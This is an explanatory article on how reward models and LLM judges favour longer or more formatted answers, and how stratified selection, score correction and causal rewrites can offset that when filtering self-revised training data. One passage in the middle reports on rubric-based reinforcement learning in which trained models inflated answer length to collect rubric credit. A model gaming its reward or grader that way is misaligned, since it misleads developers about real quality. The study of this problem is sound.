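# Correcting Length and Format Bias in Filtered Training Data: Stratified Selection, Score Regression and Separate Length Heads

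## How does a filtered set of revisions inherit the bias of the model that scored it?

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it to imitate example answers. A model can produce these examples itself by drafting an answer, criticising the draft and rewriting it as a revision. Rewriting sometimes makes an answer worse, so developers have a second model, the scorer, grade the revisions, and they train only on the ones it grades highest. The scorer is usually a reward model, which has learned from comparisons between answers to give each answer a numerical score. Sometimes it is an ordinary language model prompted to judge the revisions.

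Many scorers rate text higher for being longer, or for using bullet points and bold type, even when the content is no better. The revisions they select will then be longer and more heavily formatted than they need to be. Length bias is the part of a scorer's response to length that does not reflect quality. It can also favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models identify the correct solution to a maths problem less often when that solution is the wordy one. Developers can correct for length and format bias by choosing among revisions of similar length or format, by subtracting from each score the part predicted by length and format, or by using a reward model whose training separates length from quality.

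How well these corrections work depends on how the scorer's bias enters the data. Researchers have mostly studied this in settings related to self-revision, namely tests of reward models, best-of-N selection (generating N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score) and training on preference pairs. Applying their results to filtered revisions is an inference, though usually a reasonable one.

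### Draft, critique, revision, score

The precedent for the first half of the pipeline is *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a helpful chat model prompts written to provoke harmful answers, then asked it to criticise each answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 and to rewrite the answer in light of the critique. They ran four rounds for each of 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixing in ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

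Bai and colleagues used preference models (another name for reward models) only to track how the revisions changed, and did not filter at this stage. Harmlessness scores rose with each round of revision, while scores from a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons fell. They also warned that such scores become less well calibrated at high values. This is a more serious problem for filtering than for tracking, because a filter keeps the highest-scoring answers.

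*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent pipeline that adds a filter. It starts from an existing answer to a query, which may come from a public dataset or from a model. A language model writes feedback on the answer and then a refined version. The same model then compares the two versions on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the refined version wins, the loop repeats from that version, up to ten times. If it loses, the loop stops and the pipeline keeps the older version. Cayir and colleagues ran this on about 78,000 queries from TULU, a collection of instruction-tuning data, and most queries went through only one or two refinements. They then fine-tuned Llama models on the last accepted answer to each query.

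This filter makes a chain of pairwise choices rather than cutting a ranked list at some percentage, so a judge that prefers longer answers can bias the result at every step. Cayir and colleagues swap the order of the two answers to offset position bias, and they describe penalising lengthy responses as part of their method. But the judge's verdicts also become less reliable along the chain. When they repeated the comparisons, agreement with the original verdict fell from 100% on the first refinement to 80% within four, and to roughly chance level at the point where the loop stops. When the difference in quality is too small for the judge to detect, even a small preference for length or layout is more likely to decide the choice.

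Some of the newest methods include a length penalty in training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to draft, critique and revise within a single response, and part of the reward comes from a language-model judge that compares the revision with the draft. A small penalty is subtracted from the reward, starting at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and growing linearly beyond that.

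### How a reward model learns to reward length

A reward model learns from pairs. Each pair holds two answers to one prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻, and training adjusts the scores R to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the 1952 Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss has no term for quality, so using any feature that helps to tell preferred answers from rejected ones will lower it. Length is about the easiest feature to use, since every answer has a length.

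Preference data does tend to favour longer answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in several preference datasets. In LMSYS-Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239.

Preference labels favor longer answers modestly, but reward models trained on them favor longer answers more strongly. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). Always picking the longer answer agrees with the labels in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs respectively. Within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between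 length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. On WebGPT, the reward model ranked about 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, not very far above the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer.

They looked for the reason in the reward model's training. The model never became confident on most pairs. It became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the longer answer was rejected. So a minority of easy examples that favor length seems to account for much of what the model learns. Balancing the lengths in the preference data removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but a correlation of 0.62 remained on RLCD.

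A reward model can learn a format bias from even less data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. The version with a list won 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from an unbiased model. They then added pairs in which the formatted answer was always preferred. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the list version won 77.5% of the time. The same proportion raised the win rate for bold type from 57.5% to 88%.

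### What a filter does to a mild bias

Suppose that scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution and that a filter keeps the top 10% of revisions by score. The mean score of the kept revisions then lies 1.755 standard deviations above the overall mean, which is just the average of the upper tenth of a bell curve. Each standard deviation of score brings along, on average, ρ standard deviations of length, where ρ is the correlation between score and length. Hence

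shift in mean length = ρ × 1.755 standard deviations

A correlation of 0.2 is hard to see on a scatter plot, but it still shifts the mean length of the kept set by 0.35 standard deviations. Stricter filters shift it further. Keeping only the top 1% raises the multiplier to 2.665 and the shift to 0.53 standard deviations. The formula is approximate because real lengths have a long right tail.

The right ρ depends on the filter. If the filter applies one cut across the whole pool of revisions, ρ is the correlation between length and score over all answers to all prompts. If it picks the best revision for each prompt, ρ is the correlation within a prompt, which Singhal and colleagues measured. For the best of eight, the multiplier is about 1.42, so with their WebGPT figure of 0.72 the winner would be about one within-prompt standard deviation longer than the average candidate. This estimate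 is calculated from a 2023 reward model and has not been observed in a set of revisions.

A constructed example makes it possible to follow quality and length together. All its parameters are invented. Let q be the quality of a revision and L its length, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let them correlate at 0.3, so that better revisions tend to run a little longer. The scorer computes

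score = q + 0.5L + noise

where the noise is independent of both and has variance 0.45. The variance of the score is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 2. Its correlation with length is (0.3 + 0.5)/√2, or 0.57, and its correlation with quality is (1 + 0.15)/√2, or 0.81. Multiplying each by 1.755 gives the result of keeping the top 10%: mean length rises by 0.99 standard deviations and mean quality by 1.43.

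Some of that extra length is legitimate, because good revisions are longer to begin with. If the scorer computed only q + noise, without a length term, the kept set would still be 0.44 standard deviations longer than the pool, and its quality would rise by 1.46. The bias therefore adds 0.55 standard deviations of length but lowers quality by only 0.03, so checking the kept set's average quality would barely reveal it.

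When a scorer weighs length half as heavily as quality and the cut-off is strict, equally good revisions can have very different chances of passing the filter. Among revisions one standard deviation above average in quality, one of average length has an 11% chance of passing. A revision one standard deviation longer than average has a 32% chance, and one that is one standard deviation shorter has a 2.5% chance, so the long revision is almost thirteen times as likely to pass as the short one.

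### From the scorer to the trained model

In the best-known experiment on what happens after training, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depended only on length. The reward peaked at a target number of tokens and fell on either side. They used it to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those with a high reward. Language models used in place of human raters preferred the length-trained model to its starting point in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The corresponding figures for training with the learned reward model were 58%, 58% and 63%.

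This reflects rather badly on those reward models, but it does not show that longer answers win because they are longer. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each prompt from the untrained model and submitted the longest. The longest answers won 57% of the time on Stack, but only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. On WebGPT, the length-trained model did better than this method with shorter answers, which averaged 118 tokens against 141. They suspect that a second term in training, which keeps the model close to its starting point, prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to earn the reward by writing more descriptively.

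In their other, more direct measurement, they sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers only within a band. The share was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest of the gain came from answers moving into longer bands. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still cites this work as the clearest precedent for quality gains that turn out to be length gains, but adds that the evidence for the effect comes entirely from chat models.

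Zhang and colleagues' study of format bias is better controlled, because they introduced the bias themselves and so knew what to look for downstream. They first measured how strongly existing scorers favor formatting. For each kind of formatting, they built 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that feature and recorded how often the scorer preferred the formatted version. An unbiased scorer would prefer it about 50% of the time.

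| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (prompted judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

These scorers date from 2024 or earlier and the particular numbers are out of date, but the differences between scorers are still relevant. FsfairX very strongly favours bold type and somewhat less strongly disfavours emojis, while Skywork-Critic strongly favours both. Two teams that filter the same revisions with different scorers could therefore end up with visibly different formatting.

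Zhang and colleagues then used their own reward models, with and without the injected bias, to label training data. For each prompt, a Llama-3-8B model produced five answers, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on such pairs. Of all the experiments here, this selection step is the closest to filtering a model's own revisions. After training, the model used bold type and lists more often than before, even when the reward model's training data had contained neither. When the procedure was run in rounds, with fresh answers from the updated model each time, the first round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single pass over 60,000, and later rounds added more. A revision pipeline that uses its fine-tuned model to write the next drafts has the same loop, so its bias would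 probably grow in the same way.

DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answer, though, and plain fine-tuning on a filtered set does not. The experiments in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) are closer to plain fine-tuning on a filtered set. Shen fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on examples from three public instruction datasets, selected only for their long answers, and on the same number of examples with the highest quality grades from ChatGPT. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models on a scale where 1 is a draw and 2 means winning every comparison. With Alpaca, the model trained on the thousand longest examples scored 1.41 against the model trained on the thousand with the best grades. The score was 1.29 on Dolly and only 1.06 on WizardLM, where both sets held 6% of the data. Models fine-tuned on the shortest answers lost heavily to models fine-tuned on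 the full datasets.

GPT-4 may favor long answers, a possibility Shen tried to rule out. He read 50 comparisons that the long-answer model had won against a model trained on the full dataset, and found four in which GPT-4 had chosen a worse answer because it was more detailed. He also told GPT-4 to ignore length, and 94% of its verdicts stayed the same. Neither check is very strong. In 33 of the 50 comparisons, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. A length bias would affect this kind of case, although Shen thought the detail made the answers more helpful. In the second check, GPT-4's verdicts may have stayed the same because it failed to follow the instruction.

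Tests without a judge provide better support. In *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B, using 5% of each dataset and seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding. They compared the longest answers with those chosen by Deita, which combines trained quality and complexity scorers with a diversity rule. The longest answers gave higher average scores on all three datasets in the main comparison, by 57.8 to 53.5 on Alpaca, 60.0 to 57.4 on a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 answers, and 59.8 to 59.0 on WizardLM. A training set with longer answers can evidently be a better one. However, both studies picked long answers from the whole pool, which also changed the mix of prompts. Among Shen's longest thousand Alpaca examples, about 70% had instructions built on "write", "generate", "create" or "compose".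 Part of the gain may come from the tasks rather than the length of the answers.

More recent measurements show that answers still grow longer under newer scoring methods, at least in reinforcement learning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports runs on PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, with a range of language models as graders. Average answers grew from about 1,900 tokens for law and 2,400 for finance to about 4,900, just under the cap of 5,000, whichever model did the grading. The study does not settle how much of the growth was useful elaboration. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed training against rubrics, which are checklists of points that a good answer should satisfy, and found that answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Length rose with scores on items that reward including something, which a longer answer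 has more chances to satisfy, but had almost no relation to scores on items that reward leaving something out. The study reports this only as a correlation. In both studies, the model trained against the scorer continually, which applies much stronger pressure than a single pass of filtering.

I found no study that measures how length changes between the drafts and the kept set of filtered self-revisions, and the partial evidence is mixed. In one example from Cayir and colleagues, the answer to a request for a one-sentence description of summer grew wordier with each refinement when there was no judge to stop the loop. When they gave the full pipeline answers that GPT-4 had deliberately made verbose, length fell by 52%. This suggests that a judge whose criteria include conciseness can help limit length, but a pipeline that trims padded answers may still lengthen ordinary ones. They also report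 that the length-adjusted win rate of their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 34.8% with the original data to 37.5% with the refined data. This evidence is indirect, but length alone probably does not account for the whole improvement.

Revising doesn't have to lengthen an answer. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model rewrote its own solutions after being told whether they were correct. When asked to rephrase a correct solution, it typically produced a shorter one. But after training on these revisions, the model often wrote extremely long responses because it had learned to revise itself mid-answer.

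## When is a preference for length a bias, and when does it reflect quality?

Jia and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that long answers sometimes make better training data, so removing every link between length and score could make a dataset worse. A longer revision can outscore a shorter one for four reasons, not all of which are faults in the scorer.

### Four reasons why a longer revision scores higher

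For the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", a draft answer might be "Blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water, then wash it." A longer revision opens with a sentence about how annoying stains are, gives the same three steps and then repeats them as a summary. The revision adds no useful information, so if it scores higher, the scorer is rewarding length itself.

Another revision adds that the shirt should stay out of the dryer until the stain is gone, because heat can set the stain. This version is also longer, but it helps the reader more, so a good scorer should rate it higher.

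A longer revision may score higher because of a feature other than its length. Suppose the revision puts the same three steps into a numbered list, with a bold heading and a short label for each step. The layout adds words, but the scorer may be responding to the layout itself. A revision that adds "textile experts all agree" may also score higher because of its confident tone.

A prompt may also call for a long answer. Someone who asks for a complete guide to washing cotton, wool and silk needs several hundred words. A 700-word revision of that guide may well score higher than one that stops after cotton, and higher than every answer to the wine question.

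A length correction should remove the reward for padding but keep the credit for the dryer advice and for the length that the guide needs. The numbered list and the confident tone need separate corrections. The format correction should leave some of the list's advantage, because numbered steps can be easier to follow.

Correcting for length is a poor way to deal with these other features, partly because some of them are more common in short answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A filter that penalises long replies would probably keep more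 flattery. It may also favour overconfidence, since hedging adds words.

### What controlling for length removes

Whether it helps to control for length, by matching or by subtraction, depends on why the answers differ in length.

Extra words can affect a score because they make the answer longer, which a biased scorer responds to directly, and because they may make it better, which any useful scorer responds to. If the answers differ only in padding, the extra words don't change quality, and controlling for length removes only the bias. If they differ because some contain more useful advice, that advice makes them both longer and better. Controlling for length then penalizes answers such as the revision about the dryer for the words that improved them.

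Lamparth and colleagues argue that length in real preference data is linked with quality partly through thoroughness and partly through other features such as hedging and flattery. Most published corrections remove whatever part of the score length predicts, whether or not length causes it. A length correction should target the controlled direct effect, which is the change in score when the length of an answer changes and everything else about it stays the same. Estimating this effect from preference data requires either experiments or strong assumptions.

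### Why scores alone cannot separate bias from quality

In the constructed example, the scorer computed q + 0.5L + noise, and quality q and length L had a correlation of 0.3. A developer who doesn't know these parameters can still fit a line through the scores and lengths. Its slope is

0.5 (bias) + 0.3 (better revisions being longer) = 0.8

The developer sees only the 0.8, and quite different scorers would give the same result:

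| Case | Bias toward length | Correlation of quality and length | Noise variance | Slope of score on length | Variance of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 2 |
| No bias | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Nothing but bias | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 2 |

Since every variable here is normal with mean zero, the slope and the variances determine the joint distribution of scores and lengths. The three cases would therefore produce the same scatter plot however many revisions the developer scored. But the right correction per standard deviation of length is 0.5 points in the original example, zero in the case without bias, and 0.8 points in the case with only bias. Subtracting 0.8 points every time would overcorrect in the first two cases and remove real quality signal.

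A more sophisticated method does not get around this. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and answer, and that some of these factors depend on a measured nuisance feature such as length. They prove that if length has a rich enough influence on those factors, a model can recover the remaining ones, and a reward model can use only these. The proof may be sound, but it defines "bias-free" as statistically independent of length. Advice about the dryer makes answers longer, so it would count as spurious under this definition. The theorem does not establish that everything related to length should be removed.

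Ng and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't require measuring length and relies instead on differences between human labellers. If one labeller responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, the method keeps the shared factors, 3 and 4. For this to work, every labeller must respond to all the genuine factors, and no spurious factor can influence every labeller. If all the labellers liked length, the method would treat it as genuine, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, looked at 14 common preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were generally longer. That pattern doesn't prove that every labeller likes length, but it makes the second condition harder to rely on.

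### What other evidence could separate them

Human quality ratings for a sample of revisions would help the developer separate bias from quality. If the raters have no length bias, regressing their ratings on length in the original example would give a slope of 0.3, and the developer could attribute the other 0.5 of the scorer's slope to bias. If the raters add 0.2 points for each standard deviation of length, the slope of their ratings would be 0.5, and the developer would estimate the scorer's bias at 0.3 instead of the true 0.5.

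Where correctness can be checked, as on maths problems with known solutions, a developer can measure without raters whether correct answers tend to be longer, and whether the scorer favours length more than that difference justifies. *One Bias After Another* used correctness this way and found that reward models have more trouble recognising a correct solution if it is wordy. However, correctness is only part of quality, and a link between length and correctness in maths may not hold for other topics, such as laundry advice.

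The most direct evidence of whether a preference for length is a bias comes from controlled rewrites, which change an answer's length but not its content. In the constructed example, making a revision one standard deviation longer without changing its quality raises its score by 0.5 on average, and this increase is the bias. However, it is hard to write a longer version that differs in no other way.

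### Hu and colleagues: desirability and information

Hu and colleagues split a judge's preference into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. They assume that the quality a judge perceives is proportional to the sum of the two.

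To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions in various styles, and a GPT-4 judge compared the results with GPT-4's ordinary answers. An ordinary answer pasted three times in a row lost more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. So length alone did not determine this judge's preferences, though pasting an answer three times is such an obvious defect that the test is weak evidence of how the judge treats milder padding.

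Adding or removing information had a large effect. Concise answers won 16% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, and detailed answers won 66%. Hu and colleagues also gave the three versions to ten reward models, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest.

The preference for longer answers had a limit. When Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its answers within a given length range, the win rate rose from 21% for answers of up to 200 words to 71% for 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67% for 800 to 1,000 words, although measured information was still rising. They suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because consistency drops.

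They then asked 25 people who work with language models to make the same kind of comparison. These raters preferred the concise version 11% of the time and the detailed version 62% of the time, so they liked detail about as much as GPT-4 did. The detail may have improved the answers, or people and GPT-4 may share a bias, but the study doesn't show which.

In one case, the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4, as the judge, chose a very long answer while the human raters chose a much shorter one. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the question didn't need it. This shows a weakness in information mass, which doesn't distinguish information the reader wants from information the reader doesn't want. A scorer that rewards both equally is still biased. The experiments support the claim that desirability and information both matter, but they don't show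 that their effects are additive.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much of a model's improvement remains when its answers are compared with answers of similar length. Preference training with DPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model by 4.7 points against the standard reference answers and by 3.2 points against length-matched ones. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Matching on length removes the advantage of useful detail as well as padding, so the drop in the gains may not all be bias.

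### Kim, Oh and Lee: same content, different length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried controlled rewrites, starting with 50,000 pairs from public preference data in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a language model against a reward model.) GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in two ways. Content-fixed rewrites change the length by adding or cutting filler, repeating or pruning sentences, paraphrasing, or changing the format. Length-fixed rewrites keep the answer within its original length band, one of five, but drop details or substitute different information. A small classifier checked whether the content had stayed the same or changed as intended.

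To look for bias, they scored each original pair, then replaced one answer at a time with rewrites that kept its content the same. They counted a pair as length-biased if the ranking reversed in more than half of these comparisons. With OpenLLaMA-3B as the reward model, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) met this test.

Kim and colleagues selected pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, so this result doesn't estimate how common length bias is in preference data. Some of the reversals may also have causes other than length. Format changes count as content-fixed edits, so a reward model that scores lists higher could reverse its ranking without responding to length. When two answers have nearly equal scores, almost any edit could reverse their ranking.

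Kim and colleagues then turn the reversed pairs into training data. Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B to a version of A shortened to B's length. They add the shortened A and B as a new pair, with B as the preferred answer. They also add pairs that teach the model to prefer A to an equally long version with worse content, for a total of 412,286 pairs. The suspect reward model itself provides the label favouring B when the lengths are equal, so any bias it has toward formatting or tone can pass into the new data.

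Retraining removed the preference for length. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen the much shorter answer, the original reward model ranked that answer higher 25% of the time and the retrained one 49%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, went from 48.6% to 50.6%, which is also about chance. These results alone would fit a reward model that had stopped responding to length but had learned little about quality.

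The results after reinforcement learning are more encouraging. A language model trained against the retrained reward model won 32.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons with Llama-2-7B-chat, up from 28.5% with the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter on average. AlpacaEval's judges tend to favour long answers, so winning more often with shorter ones suggests that the retrained model's scores partly reflected quality.

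### Pooled and within-prompt associations

Differences between prompts cause a separate problem, which a developer can solve without knowing anything about quality. Consider three answers to a simple question and three to a request for a long guide, with invented scores:

| Prompt | Lengths (hundreds of words) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Long guide | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |

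Within each prompt, the score falls by one point for every extra hundred words. But a line fitted through all six answers rises by 0.71 points per hundred words, because the guide's answers are longer and score higher.

Lamparth and colleagues give the general relation in an appendix. For a single feature, let L and R be length and score, measured from their overall averages, and let L̄ₓ and R̄ₓ be their averages for prompt x. Then

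E[L·R] = E[(L − L̄ₓ)(R − R̄ₓ)] + E[L̄ₓ·R̄ₓ]

where E stands for the average over all answers. The first term on the right is the within-prompt part and the second is the between-prompt part. In the example they are −0.67 and 4, which add up to 3.33. The variance of length splits in the same way, into 0.67 and 4, or 4.67 in total, and 3.33 divided by 4.67 gives the pooled slope of 0.71. Put another way, the pooled slope is an average of the within-prompt slope of −1 and the between-prompt slope of +1, with weights of one seventh and six sevenths.

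Lamparth and colleagues call the within-prompt slope the centred reliance, because it comes from fitting the line after subtracting each prompt's average score and length. In this example, correcting with the pooled slope instead would harm a filter that picks the best revision for each prompt. Subtracting 0.71 points per hundred words would change the within-prompt slope from −1 to −1.71, strengthening the scorer's existing preference for short answers.

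If the filter applies one score cutoff to the whole pool, score differences between prompts affect what it keeps, but these differences are not very trustworthy. The training loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so subtracting 4 points from the score of every answer to the guide prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The centred reliance would also stay at −1, but the pooled slope would go from 0.71 to −0.14.

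Centring accounts for prompts that call for longer answers, but it does not separate padding from useful content, because both can raise the scores of longer answers to the same prompt.

The pooled and within-prompt associations also differ in real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length across the whole pool and subtracts it, assuming that real quality differences average out. Over five reward models and the AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five models mildly favoured longer answers to the same prompt before the correction, and four favoured shorter ones after it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers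 after the correction.

Most of these correlations are small. On AlpacaEval, the smallest Skywork model's correlation changed the most, from +0.09 to −0.23. With a correlation of −0.23, a filter that kept the best of eight revisions would choose one about a third of a within-prompt standard deviation shorter than the average candidate.

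## How does selection within length and format strata work?

Stratified selection groups revisions into strata of similar length or format and, without changing their scores, ranks each revision only against others in its stratum. If a scorer gives extra points for length, all revisions in a narrow length band get about the same bonus, so the bonus hardly affects their ranking within the band.

### One cut-off per band

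For length alone, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose the feature to control, such as the number of words.
2. Cut the pool of revisions into bands of that feature.
3. Rank the revisions in each band by score.
4. Keep a set number, the quota, from the top of each band.

The table below applies this to twelve revisions with invented lengths and scores. The length bands divide at 150 and 300 words, and the filter keeps three revisions.

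| Revision | Words | Band | Score | Top three by raw score | Best of each band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | short | 4.1 | | |
| B | 100 | short | 5.9 | | kept |
| C | 120 | short | 4.8 | | |
| D | 140 | short | 5.2 | | |
| E | 160 | middle | 5.5 | | |
| F | 200 | middle | 6.8 | | kept |
| G | 240 | middle | 6.1 | | |
| H | 280 | middle | 6.4 | | |
| I | 320 | long | 7.4 | kept | |
| J | 360 | long | 7.0 | | |
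| K | 400 | long | 7.9 | kept | kept |
| L | 450 | long | 7.2 | kept | |

The three highest-scoring revisions are all long, averaging 390 words compared with 238 for the whole pool. Selecting the best from each length band instead gives an average of 233 words. Each band then has its own cut-off (5.9, 6.8 and 7.9). This is equivalent to coarsely correcting the scores by subtracting a different constant in each band, then applying a single cut-off.

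Stratifying replaces I and L with B and F, which have lower scores. Whether this lowers quality depends on why I and L scored well, and we can't tell that from the scores alone.

The quotas determine how long the kept answers will be. Taking the same proportion from every band reproduces the pool's length distribution. The pool consists of revisions, so if rewriting made the answers longer, these quotas preserve all of the increase. To keep answers about as long as the original drafts, a developer has to base the quotas on the drafts. For example, if two thirds of the drafts had under 150 words and the rest had between 150 and 300, the filter would keep B, D and F, which average 147 words. If good revisions tend to be longer, the best target is somewhere above the drafts' distribution, and finding it requires outside evidence such as human ratings.

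D gets in with a score of 5.2, lower than every revision in the other two bands. A quota always keeps the best of a band, even when the whole band is bad. *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called combination++, which similarly ranks within strata and fills quotas, but stratifies by task type instead of length. A classifier sorts the examples into seven types, such as maths, coding and factual questions, and each type gets a quota. Within a type, the method groups examples with similar meanings into as many clusters as the quota has places, and keeps the highest-scoring example from each cluster. The score is estimated difficulty multiplied by estimated quality. If the best example in a cluster scores below a threshold, the method gives that cluster's place to the best remaining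 example.

Selection within length bands could also use a threshold, but applying the same raw-score threshold to every band would bring the length bias back. In the table, a minimum score of 6 would eliminate every short revision. The threshold would have to use a measure that doesn't favour length, such as a check for correct answers.

Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and fine-tuned five models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, models trained on examples selected with quotas and clusters did better than models trained on the examples that ranked highest on the same score, or on the whole pool. The comparison tested quotas and clusters together, so the contribution of the quotas alone is unknown. In another test, they started from a pool dominated by two of the seven task types. The quotas restored the balance, but the resulting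 model was no better than one trained on a random sample of the unbalanced pool. They tried only one kind of imbalance and warn against reading much into the result, but quotas on length could likewise produce the intended mix without improving the model.

### Three kinds of length matching

Developers can match on length by setting quotas, comparing each revision with its own draft, or keeping only preference pairs with answers of similar length. All three methods could be called length-matched selection, but they control different things.

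Quotas fix the length distribution of the kept set, but the length of an individual answer can still change. Suppose a simple question has a 100-word draft and a 400-word revision, while a request for a long guide has a 400-word draft and a 100-word revision. Keeping both revisions reproduces the drafts' length distribution exactly, although the 400-word answer is probably padded and the 100-word answer is probably incomplete. Quotas also don't directly control the mix of prompts, though the long band will tend to fill with prompts that call for long answers.

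Draft matching rules out this kind of swap. The developer discards any revision whose length differs from its draft's by more than, say, 10%, and then selects by score among the rest. This holds length nearly constant for each prompt. The length distribution of the kept set can still shift, because a biased scorer with a single cut-off can keep more of the prompts with long drafts. Draft matching also doesn't remove padding already in the draft.

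A percentage tolerance is very strict for short drafts. The 12-word draft about the wine stain could grow by only one word, so the filter would reject the revision with the useful advice about the dryer. Allowing a fixed number of extra words on top of the percentage would help. In a pipeline that revises repeatedly, such as Refine-n-Judge, the filter should compare each revision with the first draft, because if each version may be 10% longer than the one before, ten rounds can make an answer 2.6 times as long.

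Pair matching is for preference training, since plain fine-tuning has no rejected answers. If the two answers in every pair are about equally long, the pairs give the model little information about which length to prefer. Matching doesn't control overall length, so every pair could consist of two 700-word answers. It also discards the pairs that differ most in length, including those where the longer answer won because it had more useful detail. Kim and colleagues' method creates matched pairs by shortening the longer answer to the length of the other.

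A looser approach balances how often the longer answer wins, without matching the lengths within a pair. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, do this when they train the small reward models that select their data. (This is a different team from the one that studied bold type and lists.) They divide the training pairs into those where the preferred answer is at least as long as the rejected one, a share f⁺ of the data, and those where it is shorter, a share f⁻. The share of the sample that comes from the pairs with a longer or equally long winner is then

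exp(f⁺/τ) / (exp(f⁺/τ) + exp(f⁻/τ))

where τ is a setting called the temperature. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time and τ is 1, the formula lowers its share to 55%. Higher temperatures bring it closer to half, but with τ below about 0.5 the formula makes the imbalance worse. Even an equal split balances only the number of wins. The preferred answer could be 200 words longer in half of the pairs and 20 words shorter in the other half, and length would still help to predict the winner.

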